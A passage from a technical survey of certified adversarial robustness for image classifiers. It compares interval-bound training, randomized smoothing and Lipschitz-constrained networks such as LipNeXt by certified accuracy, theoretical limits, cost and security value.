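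Mao and colleagues compared several methods on the same small CIFAR-10 network. One of them, IBP-R, is adversarial training with a weak penalty based on interval bounds, and its accuracies come from its original paper:

| Training | Limit per colour value | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
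| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At 2/255, the networks with looser ranges had higher certified and clean accuracy, so IBP training was restricting the network more than certification required. At 8/255, IBP-R's weak penalty was no longer enough, and the two methods with very tight ranges certified more images.

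### Do the reported gains survive equal tuning?

Papers on certified training usually compare a new method with published results for older ones, which came from different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. *CTBENCH* put six methods into one library with the same network design and verifier, and tuned each one. It also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. Most methods then did better than in their original papers, and the older ones often improved the most.

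Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that even this comparison is incomplete, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy and a single result shows only one such trade-off. They ran an automated search over 300 settings per method on each benchmark and kept those that no other setting beat on both accuracies.

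The table gives certified accuracy for IBP first and MTL-IBP second. For Kaulen and colleagues, it shows the result from whichever of their listed settings certified more images. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and limit | Original papers | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10%, 93.62% | 93.80%, 93.90% | 94.00%, 93.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85%, 63.24% | 55.99%, 64.41% | 55.99%, 64.54% |
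| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97%, 35.44% | 35.28%, 35.41% | 35.35%, 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87%, 26.09% | 19.82%, 27.73% | 21.60%, 30.67% |

At small limits, MTL-IBP keeps its lead, which is more than eight percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and grew on Tiny ImageNet with better tuning. At the larger limits, it has no clear advantage in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant because repeated training runs varied by about that much.

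Newer methods keep some advantage in clean accuracy at 8/255, but tuning reduced that too. The original papers reported 48.9% for IBP and 53.4% for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found settings with 52.6% and 54.2%, at nearly the same certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP also improved at 2/255, from 67.6% clean and 57.1% certified in *CTBENCH* to 76.3% and 60.9%. A researcher who compared a new method with the earlier figures would have credited it with gains that tuning alone could achieve.

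Even after tuning, training a network to be certifiable lowers its clean accuracy. In *CTBENCH* at 8/255, the MTL-IBP network and a standard adversarially trained network were almost equally accurate under attack, at 36.0% and 35.9%. The verifier certified 35.4% of images for the MTL-IBP network, nearly as many as withstood the attack, but that network's clean accuracy was only 54.3%, compared with 78.7% for the standard one.

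The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at a limit of 0.3, *CTBENCH* found 452 of the 10,000 test images on which none of the six networks could be certified. If the failures had been independent, there would have been almost no such images. Some images may be hard for every method based on intervals, which would help explain why progress at large limits has stalled.

All the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but they also repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings. The results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. Part of the drop may be due to having fewer images left to train on.

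## How do smoothing and interval methods compare in strength and cost?

Interval methods certify an image against perturbations of limited size in the ℓ∞ norm, while Gaussian smoothing uses the ℓ2 norm. Comparing their certified accuracies requires converting one norm into the other, which puts smoothing at a strong disadvantage on large images.

### Why smoothing struggles with a limit per pixel

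A certified Euclidean radius must reach 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet to cover every change of up to 8/255 per colour value. A radius of 1 covers changes of up to 4.6/255 per colour value on CIFAR-10 but only 0.66/255 on ImageNet, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Three papers from 2020 show that no noise avoids the problem for ℓ∞, or for any ℓp norm with p above 2. (The ℓp norm is the pth root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. It approaches ℓ∞ as p grows.)

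The most general result comes from Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. Suppose that some noise η guarantees an ℓp radius of ε for every base classifier, at every input where the top class leads the vote by more than δ. Then

average of ‖η‖² ≥ (ε²/800) × n^(2 − 2/p) × (1 − δ)/δ²,

where ‖η‖ is the Euclidean length of the noise. For p = 2 the right-hand side grows in proportion to n, so the noise per coordinate can stay the same. For ℓ∞ it grows with n², so the noise per coordinate has to grow with √n, which makes it seven times as strong on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. The proof has three steps:

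1. The noise has to hide the attack. If noisy copies of x and of x + v looked too different, some base classifier could tell them apart and vote differently on them. For every allowed v, the probability of any event may therefore differ by at most δ between the two sets of copies.
2. Hiding a shift of length L takes noise with a spread of order L/δ in the direction of the shift, if δ is small.
3. The box of allowed ℓ∞ changes has corners at a distance of ε√n, and shifts about this long exist in at least n/2 perpendicular directions. The noise has to be wide in all of them, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared widths add up to something of order ε²n².

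The constant in the bound is loose. For a limit of 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the formula requires typical noise of at least 0.09 per colour value on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. Gaussian smoothing needs about 30 times as much, 2.6 and 18. The theorem therefore allows the required noise to be smaller by a constant factor, but not to grow more slowly.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, bound the ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify when the noise is symmetric and independent in each of the n coordinates, with standard deviation σ. If the base classifier adds up the coordinates, the noise moves the sum by about σ√n, while an attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε moves it by εn, so an ε of order σ/√n is enough to change the vote. When the top two classes have 99% and 1% of the vote, no such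 noise can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 7.1σ/√n. Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√n.

Noise drawn uniformly from a cube does much worse. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the noise changes each of the n coordinates by at most b, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/n even when the vote is unanimous. For b = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this is less than 0.1/255. The cube has sharp edges, so any noisy copy that lands outside the original cube reveals that the input was shifted. With thousands of coordinates, even a tiny shift pushes many copies over an edge.

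Blum and colleagues report that Yang and others independently found a similar limit. A certifier that uses only how often each label comes up under noise can't achieve useful certified accuracy against ℓ∞ changes larger than the order of 1/√n.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information in large images. This conclusion is less certain than the theorem, because larger images also tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out. Averaging 7 by 7 blocks turns a 224-pixel image into a 32-pixel one and reduces the noise from the σ of 3.2 needed for 8/255 on ImageNet to 0.46, the same as on CIFAR-10. The necessary noise therefore grows only as fast as the image's tolerance for it. But a classifier that relies on these averages has little more detail to use than a 32-pixel image contains, which is a serious handicap when it has to choose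 among 1,000 classes.

### Splitting the image or discarding noisy copies

The proofs cover certificates that work for every base classifier and use only votes. Knowledge about images or the classifier might still help.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, rely on the redundancy of neighbouring pixels. They divide the pixels of each 2 by 2 block between two smaller images, smooth each one separately, and add up the vote shares. If the top class gets shares p₁ and p₂, the certified Euclidean radius is

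(σ/√2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With a 99% vote in each half, the radius is 3.3σ, compared with 2.3σ for a 99% vote on the whole image. It is larger because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between the halves. An attack of length L that treats the halves equally puts 0.71L into each.

The method gains only if the half-images are easy enough to recognise. When the whole image gets 99% of the vote, each half has to get more than 95%. For a linear classifier whose evidence is spread evenly over the pixels, halving the image lowers each half's share to exactly 95%, so the method gains nothing. A deep network may do better on photographs, but the method would probably do badly on data where every coordinate matters.

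Xia and colleagues present their method as a remedy for an ℓ2 radius that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the image size. They start from a bound of 5/√n times the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise. With a fixed σ, the ball's radius is about σ√n, so the bound is about 5σ for any n. The bound shrinks only if σ falls as n grows, and their plot of the shrinkage sets σ to 1/√n. For an ℓ∞ limit, splitting can improve the radius by a factor of √2 at the same vote shares, but it does not change the dependence on n. They also mention projected smoothing, a 2023 method by Pfrommer and others that works in a lower-dimensional projection of the input. It helps most if the images lie close to a low-dimensional space.

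Discarding the noisy copies that the network can't classify clearly, and counting votes only from the rest, can also limit the damage from noise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then give too large a radius. In its example, the input is a single number, the noise has σ = 1, and the filter keeps only copies below −1, which get label 0, and copies above 1, which get label 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the winning label changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

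The formula fails because moving the input also changes how many copies the filter keeps. Counting votes as shares of all copies, including the discarded ones, fixes this. The two labels then have shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the two-class formula gives the correct radius of 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found that labels changed inside wrongly computed radii for a publicly released filter of this kind.

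### The trade-off set by σ

Within the ℓ2 norm, the choice of σ trades accuracy for a larger radius. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with an unmodified classifier behind a diffusion denoiser, a combination introduced by Carlini and others. The columns give certified accuracy at each radius, and the last row is a method of their own:

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
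|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| σ chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The zeros are at radii too large to certify with 10,000 votes. The largest certifiable radius is 0.80 for σ = 0.25 and 1.60 for σ = 0.5.

Since the best σ varies from image to image, an obvious idea is to choose it separately for each one. But the smoothing theorem compares votes taken with the same σ, so the comparison fails if an attacker's small change also switches σ. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. Their method, which shares its name with that of Xia and colleagues but is unrelated, therefore certifies the choice of σ as well:

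1. A network looks at noisy copies of the image and votes for σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Ordinary smoothing gives a radius within which this choice can't change.
2. A classifier votes on fresh copies with the chosen σ, which gives a radius within which the label can't change.
3. The smaller of the two radii is the certificate.

Each vote gets half of the permitted error rate, which lowers the largest radius at σ = 0.5 only from 1.60 to 1.59.

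Sun and colleagues compare their method mainly with Multiscale, an earlier way of varying σ, and report relative gains of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, or about six percentage points each. A fixed σ of 0.5 did better than their method at all the radii in the table up to 1.25, even though only the variable-σ classifier had extra training for its task. The same was true on ImageNet at every radius they report up to 1.5. The new method's advantage is that a single system gives some certificates at every radius. An operator who already knows which radius matters may do better with one well-chosen σ.

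### LipNeXt

Lipschitz-constrained networks certify Euclidean radii without sampling. If the vector of class scores moves by at most 1 for each unit the input moves, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 per unit. A lead of 1 over every other class therefore certifies a radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. This bound is usually loose, but it is tight if every layer preserves distances. Linear layers do this when their weight matrices are orthogonal (rotations and reflections). Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most such networks had at most 32 million parameters.

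Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with up to two billion parameters. An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so they multiply the matrix by a small rotation instead. They approximate the rotation with a few terms of a power series, which is accurate because each step is small, and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

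The network must also combine information from different parts of the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves distances only if it shifts the picture and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no ordinary convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the results with the orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

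### Certified accuracies

The table gives results for Euclidean radii. The smoothing rows again use a diffusion denoiser. The LipNeXt rows for CIFAR-10 come from a 512-million-parameter network that Hu and colleagues trained partly on generated images.

| Images | Method | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
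| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 73.5% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual Randomized Smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | 0.5 | 70.5% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | Dual Randomized Smoothing (Sun and colleagues) | 1 | 74.0% | 48.0% |
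| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certified more than twice as many images as LipNeXt and had much higher clean accuracy. Part of this lead may come from the ready-made denoiser and classifier, which were trained differently. LipNeXt improved on earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks, from 14.2% to 22.4%, although the network that scored 14.2% had only 51 million parameters. On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are close. LipNeXt certified 55.8% of images at radius 0.42, while smoothing certified 57.0% at radius 0.5 and therefore at least as many at 0.42.

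The next table collects earlier results for limits per colour value on CIFAR-10, including two kinds of training that give no certificate.

| Training | ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (Zhang and colleagues) | about 8/255 | above 94% | 0.05% | no certificate |
| Adversarial training (*CTBENCH*) | 8/255 | 78.7% | 35.9% | no certificate |
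| MTL-IBP (*CTBENCH*) | 8/255 | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 2/255 | 76.3% | at least 60.9% | 60.9% |

At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues found MTL-IBP settings that certified even more images, 64.5%.

A Euclidean certificate also implies an ℓ∞ certificate, so smoothing and interval methods can be roughly compared. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3/255 in every colour value. The smoothed classifier that certified 57.0% of images at that radius therefore has at least 57.0% certified accuracy at 2/255, somewhat below the best interval-trained networks. At a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover 8/255, the best smoothing result in the earlier table was 8.8%, compared with about 35% for interval training.

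Converting in the other direction, from an interval certificate to a Euclidean one, works badly. An interval certificate for 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.03, because an attacker might put the whole perturbation into one colour value. Each method is strongest in its own norm, so the choice between them depends first on the kind of change an attacker can make.

### Why an average radius can mislead

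Papers on smoothing often summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero. This average gives a lot of weight to images that are already very safe. At σ = 0.5 with 100,000 votes, raising an image's vote share from 99.9% to 100% adds 0.41 to its radius, while raising it from a bare majority to 60% adds 0.12.

Suppose classifier A gets 80% of images right, each with 90% of the vote and a radius of 0.63, so its average radius is 0.50. Classifier B gets 40% right, each with 99.9% of the vote and a radius of 1.50, so its average radius is 0.60. B has the higher average, but at radius 0.5 it protects half as many images as A.

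The score also depends on σ and the number of samples. At σ = 3 with 100,000 samples, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a frog would have an average radius of 1.14, well above the 0.799 that Jeong and Shin reported for a serious method. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii alongside clean accuracy makes such differences visible.

### What each method costs

| | Smoothing | Interval-based training | LipNeXt |
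|---|---|---|---|
| Work to certify one image | 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network | About two runs for plain IBP, or up to 1,000 seconds with a complete verifier | One run |
| Work to answer without certifying | Typically 100 runs or more | One run | One run |
| Guarantee | Usually 99.9% confidence per image | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Abstentions | When the vote is too close | None | None |
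| Suitable networks | Any | Those whose layers a verifier can bound tightly | Only those built from distance-limiting layers |
| Size in these experiments | 857 million parameters, including the denoiser | Mostly a seven-layer convolutional network | Up to 2 billion parameters |

Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 samples on one graphics card, and 23 seconds for their own method. At 14 seconds each, the full test set of 10,000 images would take about 39 hours. The noisy copies don't depend on one another, so the work can be divided among several cards.

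Complete verification of interval-trained networks can take even longer. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Reducing the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 cut this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best.

Smoothing still needs extra computation after certification, because the operator has to take a vote for every answer. For a system that handles millions of images a day, 100 runs per image may be a heavier burden than a single compute-intensive round of testing. Interval-trained networks and LipNeXt instead need more effort in training. Training LipNeXt's two-billion-parameter ImageNet network took the equivalent of 18 minutes per pass through the data on a machine with eight H100 processors. Smoothing can use an existing classifier with no training if a good denoiser is available.

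Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because up to 0.1% of its certificates may be false, and that reducing this rate takes far more samples. The second claim is overstated. When the vote is unanimous, the number of samples needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of the inverse error rate. Reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion therefore takes three times as many samples. If the number of samples stays the same, the largest certifiable radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. No number of samples makes the error rate zero, but at one in a billion, a false certificate is more likely to come from a programming error, which can also occur in deterministic methods.

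Comparisons across the three families are rare. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the main verification competition controls for hardware and running time but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. The times given here come from different machines and networks, so only large differences are informative.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that certificates may amount to "security theater" if they give users false confidence. Their main point is that an attacked image can also have a certificate, so users cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has already attacked the input.

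For example, if a clean image is 0.5 from a flat boundary and an attacker moves it by 1.2 to a point 0.7 past the boundary, the attacked image can get a certificate of up to 0.7, compared with at most 0.5 for the clean image. In published tests, researchers know the true label and count wrong answers as failures, but an operator doesn't know the true label.

Defenders of certificates have a good reply if they can assume that no attack is longer than some limit r. Suppose the operator accepts only predictions with a certified radius of at least r. The clean original of any attacked image then lies within that radius, so the classifier gives both images the same prediction. The operator still can't tell whether an attack took place, but knows that no attack changed the prediction. In the example, an operator who expected attacks of length 1.2 would have rejected a certificate of 0.7. Cullen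 and colleagues accept this guarantee, and add that the prediction may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to an attack.

This rule also rejects clean images that have small certificates. With the ImageNet smoothing results above, an operator who required a radius of 1 would get a correct, accepted answer for only 52.4% of clean images.

The assumption about the attacker is harder to justify. A rotated picture can be very far from the original in every ℓp norm while looking almost the same. An attacker can also choose a norm that the certificate covers poorly, as the conversion between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ shows. Certifying against several kinds of change would cover more attacks, but each one adds computation.

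Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where a search would be pointless, and they recommend keeping them from untrusted users. This may slow down an attacker who can only send queries, but it does little against one who has the network and can compute the certificates without help. In either case, the guarantee inside the radius still holds.

They also consider the replies that partial protection is better than none and that certificates are still a research tool for specialists. They respond that the word "guarantee" encourages people to neglect other defences, and that non-specialists will increasingly rely on these systems. They offer no measurements to support these claims about people's behaviour, though they call for studies of how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

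Their more concrete complaint is that many certificates are too small to rule out changes that nobody would notice. On ImageNet, a perturbation of length 5 is barely visible, but the largest radius in the results above is 1, and the best method certified only about half of the images at that radius.
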